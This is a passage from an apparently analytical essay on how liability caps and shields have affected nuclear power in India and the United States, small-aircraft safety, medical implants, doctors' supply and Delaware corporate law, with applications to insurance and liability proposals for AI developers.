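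The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are, which is very uncertain. If a single reactor causes $90 billion of damage once in every 10,000 years of operation, the part above the cap costs the public an average of about $7.4 million per reactor per year. If it happens once in a million years, the figure is $74,000. Published estimates also vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

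Even $22 million is only about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor. That seems too small to explain why the industry insists it can't build new reactors without the cap. Companies and their lenders probably worry more about ruin than about the average cost of accidents.

The subsidy is explicit for small reactors. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors designed by the American company NuScale would need at most $74 million of liability insurance, and the federal government would cover damage above that, up to $560 million.

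### Bhopal and India's 2010 law

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas, killing thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. India sued the parent company in the United States for more than $3 billion, but an American judge sent the case to India, where the government settled in 1989 for $470 million. Many Indians concluded that a foreign company could cause a catastrophe in their country and leave without paying adequately for it.

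India had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 2008, and American reactor makers wanted a law that made only the plant's operator liable for accidents. In June 2010, while Parliament was considering a nuclear liability bill, a court in Bhopal sentenced seven former managers of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary to two years in prison over the 1984 gas leak. The public was outraged at how light the sentences were, and opposition parties pressed for tougher rules on suppliers.

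The Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, passed later that year, made operators strictly liable up to 15 billion rupees, about $180 million at recent exchange rates. Section 17(b) let an operator that had paid compensation recover the money from a supplier whose equipment had "patent or latent defects" or whose services were substandard. Section 46 preserved victims' right to sue the operator under other laws. Sharma's *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* quotes both provisions.

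These rules differed from the international conventions on nuclear liability, which generally protect suppliers by making only the operator liable. *Back in Play*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American companies considered the risk too great. In 2015 the two governments promoted an Indian insurance pool to cover the risk, but suppliers objected to the cost and the remaining exposure.

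A supplier could avoid Indian liability by declining to sell in India, though not by moving its factory. Because India wanted the reactors, its law was vulnerable to a boycott. An American state's product liability law usually isn't, because few companies can do without American customers.

### What the SHANTI Act changed

India's government announced plans to amend the law in February 2025, shortly before Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited the United States and France. The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which replaced it, received presidential assent on 20 December 2025. After Parliament passed the act, Modi wrote that this was "the ideal time to invest, innovate and build in India", according to World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process*. The government wants to expand nuclear capacity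 from about 9 gigawatts to 100 by 2047.

Under section 16, an operator can recover its costs from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the accident intentionally. The Act caps operators' liability according to the reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces, which is roughly three times its electrical output. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright lists the new limits, shown here beside the old one.

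| Thermal power of reactor | Cap under the 2010 law | Cap under the SHANTI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,600 MW | 15 billion rupees | 30 billion rupees (about $360 million) |
| 1,500 to 3,600 MW | 15 billion | 15 billion (about $180 million) |
| 750 to 1,500 MW | 15 billion | 7.5 billion (about $90 million) |
| 150 to 750 MW | 15 billion | 3 billion (about $36 million) |
| Up to 150 MW | 15 billion (from 10 MW) | 1 billion (about $12 million) |

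India's maximum liability cap has doubled, but few reactors will be large enough for it to apply. Westinghouse's main design produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat and Russia's newest large model about 3,200, so their operators' cap is the same as in 2010, despite fifteen years of inflation. The large French design gets a higher cap. Small reactors, which India hopes private companies will build, get much lower caps than before.

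India's central government pays for damage above the operator's cap, up to a total of 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), according to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. That is roughly $400 million, about a fortieth of the American limit. The government can set a different total under section 13(1), and India can also draw on an international fund if the damage exceeds what its own arrangements cover. Private operators must carry insurance or other financial security for their share, but plants owned by the central government are exempt.

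### Did liability keep investors away?

Suppliers repeatedly said that the 2010 law deterred them, and no American or French company completed a reactor sale while it was in force. But work on Russian reactors continued at Kudankulam, in southern India, where construction began on two more in 2017 and another two in 2021. Their supplier, Rosatom, is owned by the Russian state, which could absorb a loss that might worry private shareholders.

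State ownership can't be the whole explanation, because the French supplier EDF was also largely or wholly state-owned and still had no contract for the six reactors it hoped to build at Jaitapur. Price was also a problem at Jaitapur. Westinghouse, the most likely American supplier, went bankrupt in 2017 after enormous cost overruns on reactors in Georgia and South Carolina, and might well have struggled to deliver reactors to India under any liability law.

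Suppliers also risked only modest sums under section 17(b). An operator could recover only what it had paid, so a supplier's exposure under the clause was about $180 million at most. The budget for the third and fourth reactors at Kudankulam was about 400 billion rupees, more than 25 times the maximum exposure. Suppliers had better reason to worry about section 46. It mentioned only operators, but suppliers feared that Indian courts would also allow unlimited claims against them.

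Until the SHANTI Act, Indian law reserved nuclear power stations for state companies, so liability was hardly the main obstacle for investors who wanted to own a plant. Private companies could supply parts but couldn't build a plant and sell its electricity. A foreign company still can't hold a licence directly and has to work through an Indian company.

Nuclear power also has to compete with solar. Recent Indian auctions for solar power with storage produced prices of 3.1 to 3.5 rupees per kilowatt-hour, while India's Central Electricity Authority puts nuclear power above 6 rupees, according to CSIS. India already has more than 250 gigawatts of renewable capacity. American experience suggests that a liability cap doesn't create demand by itself. Price-Anderson has been in force since 1957, yet American utilities have built very few reactors in recent decades.

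The 2010 law probably deterred American suppliers, who had less government backing than their Russian competitor. It is much less likely that India would have had many more reactors without the law. The state monopoly blocked private owners regardless, and the price of nuclear power would have deterred many of them even without the monopoly.

The first year of the SHANTI Act hasn't settled the matter. In July 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government had granted no private licences and would consider applications only after the rules were final (webindia123, *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted*, 2026). The government published draft rules on 14 August. NTPC, a state-owned power company, was still asking for changes on 6 September (Business Standard, *NTPC suggests four amendments to draft SHANTI rules for nuclear power*, 2026). American companies were also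 preparing comments.

Most of the reported activity has involved state companies. India's state nuclear operator agreed in October to look for sites in Gujarat, according to World Nuclear News' *NPCIL signs MoU for Gujarat nuclear power projects* (2026). On 30 November Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, announced an agreement on a new site for large and small reactors. He also said that nobody had signed it and that India had yet to give final approval, according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *Россия и Индия договорились о сооружении АЭС большой и малой мощности* (2026). The supplier closest to a new deal is therefore Rosatom, which had kept working under the old law.

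### The case against protecting suppliers

Critics mainly worry that suppliers now have less reason to take care. If a foreign company's faulty valve caused an accident, the operator would, under the 2010 law, compensate victims and then recover the money from the supplier. Under the new law, the operator bears the loss unless its contract provides otherwise. Sharma points out that operators are still free to negotiate such a term. But suppliers that stayed away for fifteen years because of this liability are unlikely to accept it, and a government eager for reactors is in a weak position to insist. Without such a term, Indian taxpayers will pay for the supplier's mistake when the operator is a state company.

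The operator still has a reason to inspect what it buys, and a supplier whose reactor failed would have trouble selling another. The draft rules add some protection by allowing a foreign design only if a trusted regulator has approved it and it already operates somewhere, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). A possible liability of $180 million was a fairly weak incentive for a company selling reactors worth billions, so removing it may not change suppliers' behaviour much.

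Victims may lose more from the removal of section 46 of the old law, which let them at least try to sue an operator for damages beyond the cap. The Indian news site The Wire notes that section 81 of the new Act also bars civil courts from hearing matters that the Act assigns to the government, regulators or a claims commission. The commission is meant to be quicker and less adversarial than a court, which would help people with small claims. After a large accident, though, the main problem would be lack of money. Sharma considers the limits grossly inadequate even for a moderate to major accident.

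India has therefore copied the American idea of concentrating liability on the operator without creating a comparable pool of money. The Act does allow a liability fund, financed by a levy on electricity bills, to help the government meet its share. The draft rules would also have experts review the caps every five years, according to The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026).

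### What nuclear insurance suggests for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar bargain for the developers of the most advanced AI models. A developer would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap and would have to carry insurance, and nobody else would be liable. Legislators who offer AI developers a conditional shield could make insurance one of the conditions.

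A cap combined with compulsory insurance can leave victims better off if the company couldn't have paid in full. If a developer worth $2 billion causes $50 billion of damage, a $20 billion cap with insurance up to that amount lets victims collect ten times what the developer alone could pay. With $20 billion at stake, the insurer has a strong reason to check how the developer works. Trout also argues that the developers most likely to push ahead are those that most underestimate the danger. Under compulsory insurance, they pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own.

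American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells nuclear liability cover in the United States, sends engineers to inspect plants, and it has no competitor that could win customers by scrutinizing them less. The utilities also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs. Each owner has a financial interest in the others' safety because a bad accident at any plant could cost every owner up to $166 million per reactor.

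But Trout's proposal reverses a central feature of nuclear law, which makes the operator liable and protects the supplier. It would make the AI developer liable and protect the businesses that use its models, although a developer is more like a reactor supplier than an operator. Trout favors this because developers usually know most about a model's flaws and can fix them most cheaply. That seems right for a dangerous capability hidden in the model, but less so when a company connects a model to a power grid without adequate checks. Protecting that company would give it less reason to be careful, as Indian critics said of protecting reactor suppliers.

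Insurance also encourages safety only if safer operators pay less. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout notes that the American government used to charge nuclear plants for its backing according to their power output, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same size. For AI risks too large for private insurers, Trout suggests a government fee on each training run of an advanced model, based on a survey of experts. Developers would benefit from reporting low risks, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. If a catastrophe destroyed the government too, nobody would be left to compensate victims, so for that kind of risk the fee could work only as a tax.

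*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably with a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Its author, Trout, now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a market for AI insurance, though the paper states that the company didn't fund the research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also takes Price-Anderson as a model and recommends that the government cover AI losses above what private insurers and the industry can bear. That would go further than Price-Anderson now does for large reactors, where Congress has promised only to consider additional relief.

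An AI pool would be harder to build than the nuclear one. Raising $15 billion from five developers instead of 95 reactors would require $3 billion from each, and a single flaw in widely used software might affect several of them at once. Tran adds that insurers and victims could dispute what counts as an AI incident. It is fairly clear whose law applies to a reactor accident because it has a definite location, but a faulty model could injure people in dozens of countries on the same day. A cap passed by the US Congress wouldn't bind courts in Germany or Brazil. To get the certainty that nuclear operators have, AI developers would need those countries to agree to a common cap by treaty.

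## Small aircraft, medical implants and doctors: measured effects of changing liability

The US Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 (GARA). American production had collapsed, and the manufacturers blamed liability. The effect of liability is easier to isolate here than in India's nuclear industry, where it is hard to separate from the effects of price and the state monopoly, because GARA reached aircraft of the same model at different times. The owner of a Cessna built in 1974 lost the right to sue at once, while the owner of the same model built in 1980 kept it until 1998. Economists have found similar comparisons for medical implants and doctors, and political scientists have tested whether states relax enforcement when competing states do.

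### Why aircraft production collapsed

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft (those that neither airlines nor the military fly) in 1978 and 928 in 1994. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, cites an industry study in which the yearly cost of claims and legal defence grew from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Aircraft last for decades, and a manufacturer could be sued over any it had ever built. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) mentions a suit against Cessna over a 47-year-old airplane. Another manufacturer, Beech, reviewed 203 crashes that federal agencies had investigated and found that the agencies had attributed none of them to a defect in design or manufacture. Beech still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim.

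Cessna stopped making small piston-engine aircraft in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991. The manufacturers said in 1987 that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each new aircraft. The figure was that high partly because production had slumped. Most of the claims concerned old aircraft, so their cost was spread over fewer new ones. Liability costs of $210 million come to $84,000 per aircraft if 2,500 are made, roughly the output of 1985, but would be less than $12,000 if 18,000 were made. The industry had also been through recessions and lost a tax credit for business buyers, and it was competing with thousands of its own used aircraft from the 1970s.

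Under the place-of-harm rule, moving abroad wouldn't have helped the manufacturers, and even closing a production line didn't end the old claims. Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits in the eight years when it made no piston aircraft.

### What Cessna promised and built

Officials openly cited jobs as their reason for changing the law. In AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), the law's supporters recall how Gerald Baliles, a former governor of Virginia who led a national commission on the airline industry, won over President Bill Clinton. Baliles told Clinton that Cessna's chairman had committed to opening a factory right away if the bill became law. The machinists' union also lobbied for it, and the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 8.

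Cessna broke ground on a factory in Independence, Kansas, that December and delivered its first new aircraft from it in 1996. According to the magazine Aviation Consumer, Cessna had promised more than 2,000 piston aircraft a year. By 2001 it had shipped about 3,000 in total, roughly a third of what that rate would have produced. Shipments by all American manufacturers tripled to 2,816 in 2000, which was still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. The average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25 per cent after inflation between 1994 and 1999, although manufacturers said this was partly because they were building more advanced models.

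The six experts GAO consulted rated the Act as the most important reason for the recovery, ahead of the strong economy and a new system that let companies share business jets. Two of the six came from associations that had campaigned for the Act. The Act plausibly helped, but nobody knows how many aircraft the industry would have built without it.

The Act may not have changed the economics of building a new aircraft very much. It removes only the claims that would arise after the aircraft is 18 years old, and at 7 per cent interest, a dollar due in 20 years is worth about 26 cents today. Claims over existing aircraft were much more pressing, but Cessna faced those whether or not it built anything new. Removing them probably did more to keep companies solvent and saleable than to encourage new production. Ed Bolen, then a Senate aide, recalls that nobody wanted to buy Piper out of bankruptcy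 because nobody could put a value on its old liabilities. Cessna had also promised at four congressional hearings to build a factory, so breaking that promise would have been embarrassing, whatever the Act had done to its costs.

### Why accidents fell when manufacturers were shielded

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents fell after aircraft manufacturers lost some of their liability. When an aircraft turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, but its design stays the same. If accidents suddenly become rarer at that age, the likely cause is a change in what owners and pilots do.

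In their 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok combined federal registration and accident records for 1982 to 2003 and drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft, giving 367,176 aircraft-years (one aircraft observed for one year). They controlled for the model, the year of manufacture and the gradual effects of age. Comparing older with younger aircraft before and after the Act, they found that losing the right to sue reduced the yearly chance of an accident by 11.2 per cent. When they followed aircraft turning 18 in the years after the Act, they found a fall of 11.6 per cent. The fall disappeared when they repeated the test as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, so age alone doesn't explain it. Tabarrok put the final estimate at 13.6 per cent in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution.

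The effect is small in absolute terms. A fleet of 10,000 such aircraft would have about 74 accidents a year, and an 11 per cent fall would mean about eight fewer.

Helland and Tabarrok explain the fall with moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Suppose an extra inspection costs an owner $400 and reduces the expected cost of accidents by $600. If the owner expects to recover half of any loss from the manufacturer, the inspection saves only $300 and isn't worth buying. Once the owner can no longer sue, it saves the full $600.

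The evidence on behaviour mostly fits this explanation. After the Act, the share of affected aircraft in active use fell by about 5 per cent, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by two-thirds from a low level. To study pilots' precautions, Helland and Tabarrok examined accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots alike. In these accidents, the crews of older aircraft became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and more of the aircraft had been inspected recently. However, the main results count accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, so some of the improvement came from people flying less.

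The number of lives this saved is less clear. The working paper estimates 58 fewer deaths a year by assuming that fatal accidents fell at the same rate as other accidents, but its breakdown shows a fall only in minor accidents. According to Tabarrok's post, the published version found that both minor and major accidents declined when no mechanical failure was involved.

Helland and Tabarrok deliberately held manufacturers' care constant by studying aircraft that had been designed at least 18 years earlier. Their results therefore can't show whether shielding companies from liability makes them design new products less carefully. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against generalising, because aviation is unusually strictly regulated and pilots have plenty of safety information. Pilots also have an unusual amount of control over whether accidents happen, and GAO attributes more than two-thirds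 of general aviation accidents to pilot error.

Congress made some allowance for people without that control. People hurt on the ground can still sue the manufacturer, as can patients on medical flights and victims who prove that it concealed relevant safety information from federal regulators. An ordinary passenger hurt by a defect in an old aircraft cannot, and Helland and Tabarrok think such victims are unlikely to recover their losses from anyone else. Pilots' associations campaigned for the Act even though their members would lose the right to sue, which suggests that many pilots thought the old system left them worse off.

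The old system may also have caused accidents by keeping worn aircraft in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led more people to fly homebuilt aircraft, which crash more often. The paper attributes a 90 per cent fall in sales to liability, which seems too much given the recessions and the glut of used aircraft. Even so, a rule that makes new products safer but much more expensive can leave people using older, more dangerous ones.

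### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

The strongest evidence that liability can hold back innovation comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. The implants began to break apart, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Its patients and their spouses, 1,605 people in all, then brought 651 suits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars from it in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

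Suppliers to makers of silicone breast implants faced similar suits. DuPont and other large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves and pacemakers. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) measured how this affected invention. They compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that had led to the problem. In a 2019 version, they report that implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices after 1990. Lower demand from frightened patients could have produced a similar pattern, so they also compared American companies with foreign ones, which had better access to foreign plastics. The American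 companies' implant patenting fell relative to their foreign competitors'. Patenting by the plastics suppliers didn't fall measurably, because implants were a negligible part of their business.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why a supplier might leave the market instead of raising its price. Suppose the most that implant makers will pay for a unit of plastic is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the supplier expects each unit sold to cost it *l* in lawsuits. At a price *p*, a share 1 − *p* of makers buy, so the supplier's profit is (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2. Without liability, the price is 0.5 and half the makers buy. If *l* is 0.4, the price is 0.7 and only 30 per cent buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no maker will pay enough to cover the supplier's legal costs, so the supplier leaves. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its revenue from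 the jaw implants.

As with India's reactors, suppliers avoided liability by refusing to sell. Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects material suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo describe this part of their analysis as only illustrative, and after such a long delay, other factors could have caused the recovery.

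They estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit of fewer failed implants. The Act probably cost patients little compensation, because DuPont had won every trial, but it did remove a solvent defendant when the implant maker was bankrupt.

Galasso and Luo suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where large companies supply general-purpose technology to start-ups that might go bankrupt if sued. An AI developer might, for instance, refuse to let a small company build a medical chatbot on its model. But DuPont had no say in how Vitek designed a jaw implant, and the plastic DuPont supplied was an ordinary material with many uses. An AI developer has much more control over how its model behaves, so shielding it from liability would remove more of the incentive to prevent harm than shielding DuPont did.

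### When liability increases research

Implants seem to be an extreme case. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied data on American manufacturing companies from 1980 to 1984. They found that companies spent more on research as liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, but less as costs rose at very high levels. Liability at the sample's average level raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent.

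Moderate liability gives a company a reason to do research, because it can often reduce its legal bill by inventing a safer product. If the bill is so large or unpredictable that no likely improvement would make the product profitable, the company saves money by abandoning the product. The effects were stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were responding to product liability.

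But Viscusi and Moore mostly compared different companies over a short period, and companies with risky products may do more research for other reasons. A 2017 study of changes in state law by Galasso and Luo supports the same conclusion. When states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits apparently have less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries.

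The effect of liability also depends on the type of innovation, so a study that counts only patents can miss it and one that counts only new products can overstate it. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), Galasso and Luo followed leading medical device companies and found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products in the categories concerned, even among companies that had not been sued. They found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in the companies' patenting. The companies seem to have kept inventing while becoming more cautious about what they sold.

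### Did capping damages bring doctors to Texas?

Doctors are a good test of whether lenient liability law attracts people because, unlike most manufacturers, they can lower their liability by moving. A doctor who moves from Illinois to Texas will generally face Texas law when treating patients there.

Texas limited malpractice damages in 2003. Supporters said beforehand that doctors were leaving the state in large numbers, and afterwards that the new law had brought a large increase. *Does tort reform affect physician supply?* (Hyman, Silver and colleagues, 2015) found no evidence for either claim. The supply of doctors wasn't measurably low before the reform and didn't measurably improve after it. The study found the same for specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, where the law should have had its strongest effect.

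Other states had similar results to Texas. In *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians*, Paik, Black and Hyman examined all nine states that introduced caps between 2002 and 2005 on damages for non-financial harm such as pain. They found no increase in the number of doctors overall, in rural areas or in high-risk specialties, except possibly plastic surgeons. Their estimates were precise enough that they would probably have detected a large effect.

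Matsa (2007), in *Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?*, used county records from 1970 to 2000 and also found that caps had no effect on the supply of doctors for the average resident. In the most remote rural areas, which have very few doctors, caps seemed to increase the number of specialists by 10 to 12 per cent, or a few doctors at most. Matsa suggests that doctors elsewhere can pass most of their liability costs on to patients, while rural doctors lose more patients if they raise prices, and they also bear more legal costs that insurance doesn't cover. This doesn't fit well with the later finding on rural doctors, but the periods and the definitions of "rural" differ.

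For a doctor considering a move, saving on malpractice insurance probably matters less than patients, colleagues and family. A large company can open an office elsewhere more easily. Even so, Texas politicians confidently described an exodus of doctors and then a return, and Hyman and colleagues couldn't find either in the data. This is a good reason to be sceptical when a governor says that companies are leaving because of liability.

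### Do states relax enforcement when their competitors do?

Lenient rules may spread even if they fail to attract investment, as long as governments believe they attract it. The best statistical evidence on this concerns pollution. Suppose Ohio inspects 100 factories a year. In a race to the bottom, Ohio will inspect fewer if a competing state inspects only 60, but it won't inspect more if the competitor inspects 140. This asymmetry matters because states might also copy one another for harmless reasons, such as learning which inspections work, but they should then copy increases as well as decreases.

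Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in how states enforced federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. States responded to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the asymmetric way the theory predicts. Konisky's doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement* (2007), reports that competition led some states to weaken their enforcement and others to strengthen it.

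More recent work has moved towards the race-to-the-bottom view. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, studied state laws that forbid environmental agencies to set stricter pollution limits than federal law requires, and found that economic competition helped spread them. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of enforcement of federal rules on air pollution and surface mining, and did find the asymmetric pattern. In mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents. The longer period and the inclusion of mining may explain the difference from Konisky's earlier result.

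These findings concern enforcement. States couldn't repeal the federal rules they were applying, but they could quietly relax them by inspecting less. A state attorney general who decides against suing an AI company has the same kind of discretion, though officials have a better reason to fear losing a mine or factory, because it can escape a strict inspector by moving. Konisky and Woods don't show that the lenient states gained any investment.

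### Why the results are hard to apply to AI

Researchers have begun to study how regulation affects spending on AI safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells a general AI model to companies that adapt it. In the model, a minimum safety standard for the adapted products doesn't reduce anyone's spending on safety unless it is so strict that the provider leaves the market. This resembles what Viscusi and Moore found for manufacturers, but the result is theoretical and can't be used to predict how strict a standard would have to be to drive a real provider out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research inside companies, reports that employees use existing and expected regulation to get funding for responsible AI work. This evidence concerns how companies divide their budgets, so it doesn't show whether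 they invest less overall or build elsewhere.

Total investment is difficult to study because very large deals make up about 73 per cent of the value of global AI investment, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). Suppose a state that normally receives $1 billion of AI investment a year passes a strict liability law, and the next year a company spends $10 billion on a data centre there because electricity is cheap. The figures would show an enormous increase after the law, even though the law didn't cause it. Helland and Tabarrok could average over thousands of aircraft, but a similar study of AI would have only a handful of leading developers to compare.

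The most important unknown is where AI developers fall on Viscusi and Moore's curve. If their expected liability is moderate, increasing it should lead to more safety research. If it is already as unpredictable as DuPont's was, increasing it could drive them out of useful markets such as medicine. AI developers can't estimate their costs from decades of claims, as aircraft manufacturers could, because courts have only begun to decide what AI developers owe.

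The fall in aircraft accidents is also a poor guide to the effects of shielding AI developers from liability, because it depended on owners and pilots taking more care. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used the chatbot, and has no equivalent of an extra inspection or a flight plan. The studies are even less informative about catastrophes. Helland and Tabarrok could detect a change of about 11 per cent because the aircraft in their records had accidents every year. No comparable record exists for a disaster that a developer could cause only once.

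## Delaware: limits on shareholder lawsuits to keep companies

An American company can put itself under Texas corporate law without moving any employees. It can incorporate in any state, and courts throughout the United States apply that state's law to disputes among its shareholders and directors. If the company later switches states, shareholders often just exchange each old share for a new one and the business carries on as before, according to *The Rise of ‘DExit’*, a guide to leaving Delaware by the law firm Jackson Walker.

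Reincorporating in another state is the easiest of the four degrees of escape. If states race to the bottom anywhere, they should do it here, and Delaware has the most to lose. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, as Delaware companies. Of the 4,297 public companies covered by *The U.S. Reincorporation Race*, from the investor voting adviser ISS, 2,686 are incorporated in Delaware, 229 in Nevada and 48 in Texas.

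Taxes and fees on companies and other business entities brought Delaware about $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, or roughly $2,000 for each resident. Tom Hals of Reuters puts their share of the state budget at 20 per cent, while *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy* (Bouthier, 2026) puts it at more than a third. The money helps the state do without a sales tax. Most of the companies' shareholders live outside Delaware, so the state collects the fees while people elsewhere bear most of the harm from lenient rules. In the two-state example, a host in this position would gain from being lax.

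### The Tesla rulings and the threat to leave

In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides corporate disputes without a jury, cancelled a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had granted Elon Musk in 2018. Musk held only 21.9 per cent of the stock, but McCormick found that he had controlled the negotiations and that most directors weren't independent of him, as Bell, Kristy and colleagues explain in *Open for Business*. Tesla gave its shareholders more information and they approved the package again. In December, McCormick refused to change her decision and awarded $345 million to the lawyers who had challenged the package.

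Musk urged companies to leave Delaware. Tesla and SpaceX moved to Texas, and Dropbox and Roblox chose Nevada. Delaware's Supreme Court then made leaving easier. In February 2025, it held in *Maffei v. Palkon* that judges should normally defer to a board that wants to move to Nevada, even if Nevada's law might suit the controlling shareholder better (Hoggatt, Litowitz and colleagues, 2026, *Is “DExit” real?*).

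After Meta disclosed that it might leave too, Matt Meyer, who had become governor in January 2025, set up a panel of experts to draft a bill and fast-tracked it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift* (2026). The bill, Senate Bill 21, became law in late March. Hals reports that lawmakers adopted it to try to stop companies leaving.

Nine months later the state's Supreme Court restored Musk's pay. It ruled only that cancelling the package was the wrong remedy, and did not decide whether McCormick had been right about Musk's control of Tesla.

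### What Senate Bill 21 changed

The bill mainly concerns deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Suppose a founder runs a company, owns 40 per cent of it, and sells it a building worth $60 million for $100 million. The founder gains $40 million on the sale and bears $16 million of the cost as a shareholder. The other shareholders lose $24 million.

Before the bill, the founder could avoid a full judicial review of the deal's fairness only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority vote of the other shareholders approved it. Either approval is now enough. The committee must have at least two members whom the board considers disinterested, and its approval must be informed, in good faith and without gross negligence. If the committee approves the purchase, the other shareholders can lose their $24 million without a vote, and a court cannot award damages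 or block the deal for breach of duty. A deal with neither approval is still protected if it was fair. Both approvals are still necessary when a controlling shareholder buys out everyone else.

The bill also narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder. Someone who can't command a majority of the votes or choose a majority of the board now counts as controlling only if they have at least a third of the voting power and enough managerial authority to have equivalent control. Musk's 21.9 per cent of Tesla would not have met that threshold. Controlling shareholders no longer owe damages for mere carelessness. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, courts must now strongly presume that the director is independent, and a suing shareholder can overcome that presumption only with substantial, specific facts.

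Such facts are often inside the company, and the bill restricts access to them too. Shareholders could already ask to inspect records before suing, but the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) now limits them largely to a fixed list that includes board minutes, papers given to the board, annual accounts and directors' independence questionnaires. An e-mail from the founder to a friendly director usually isn't on the list. To get anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific records are essential, without having seen them. If a company has kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce an equivalent.

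These changes apply even to deals made before the bill passed, except where someone had already sued or demanded records by 17 February 2025.

### The court upholds the law

The constitutional challenge, *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, came from a Clearway Energy shareholder who alleged that the company had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset connected with a wind project in Idaho. The shareholder argued that the bill unlawfully took power from the Court of Chancery and eliminated existing claims.

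On 27 February 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the legislature had changed the rules without removing the Court of Chancery's jurisdiction, because that court still hears these cases and decides whether the necessary approvals were valid. On past deals, it held that the shareholder had merely expected the law to stay the same, which isn't a property right. Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues, in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*, add that the Supreme Court would have found the process fair even if he had lost a property right.

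Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, complained that the decision gives little guidance on what would happen if legislators kept removing small pieces of the court's power. Charles Elson, a retired law professor at the University of Delaware, thought the justices had given in to political pressure. Chief Justice Collins Seitz was due to give a talk the following Monday subtitled "Delaware, Texas, Nevada, and Avoiding a Race to the Bottom".

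### What Texas and Nevada offered

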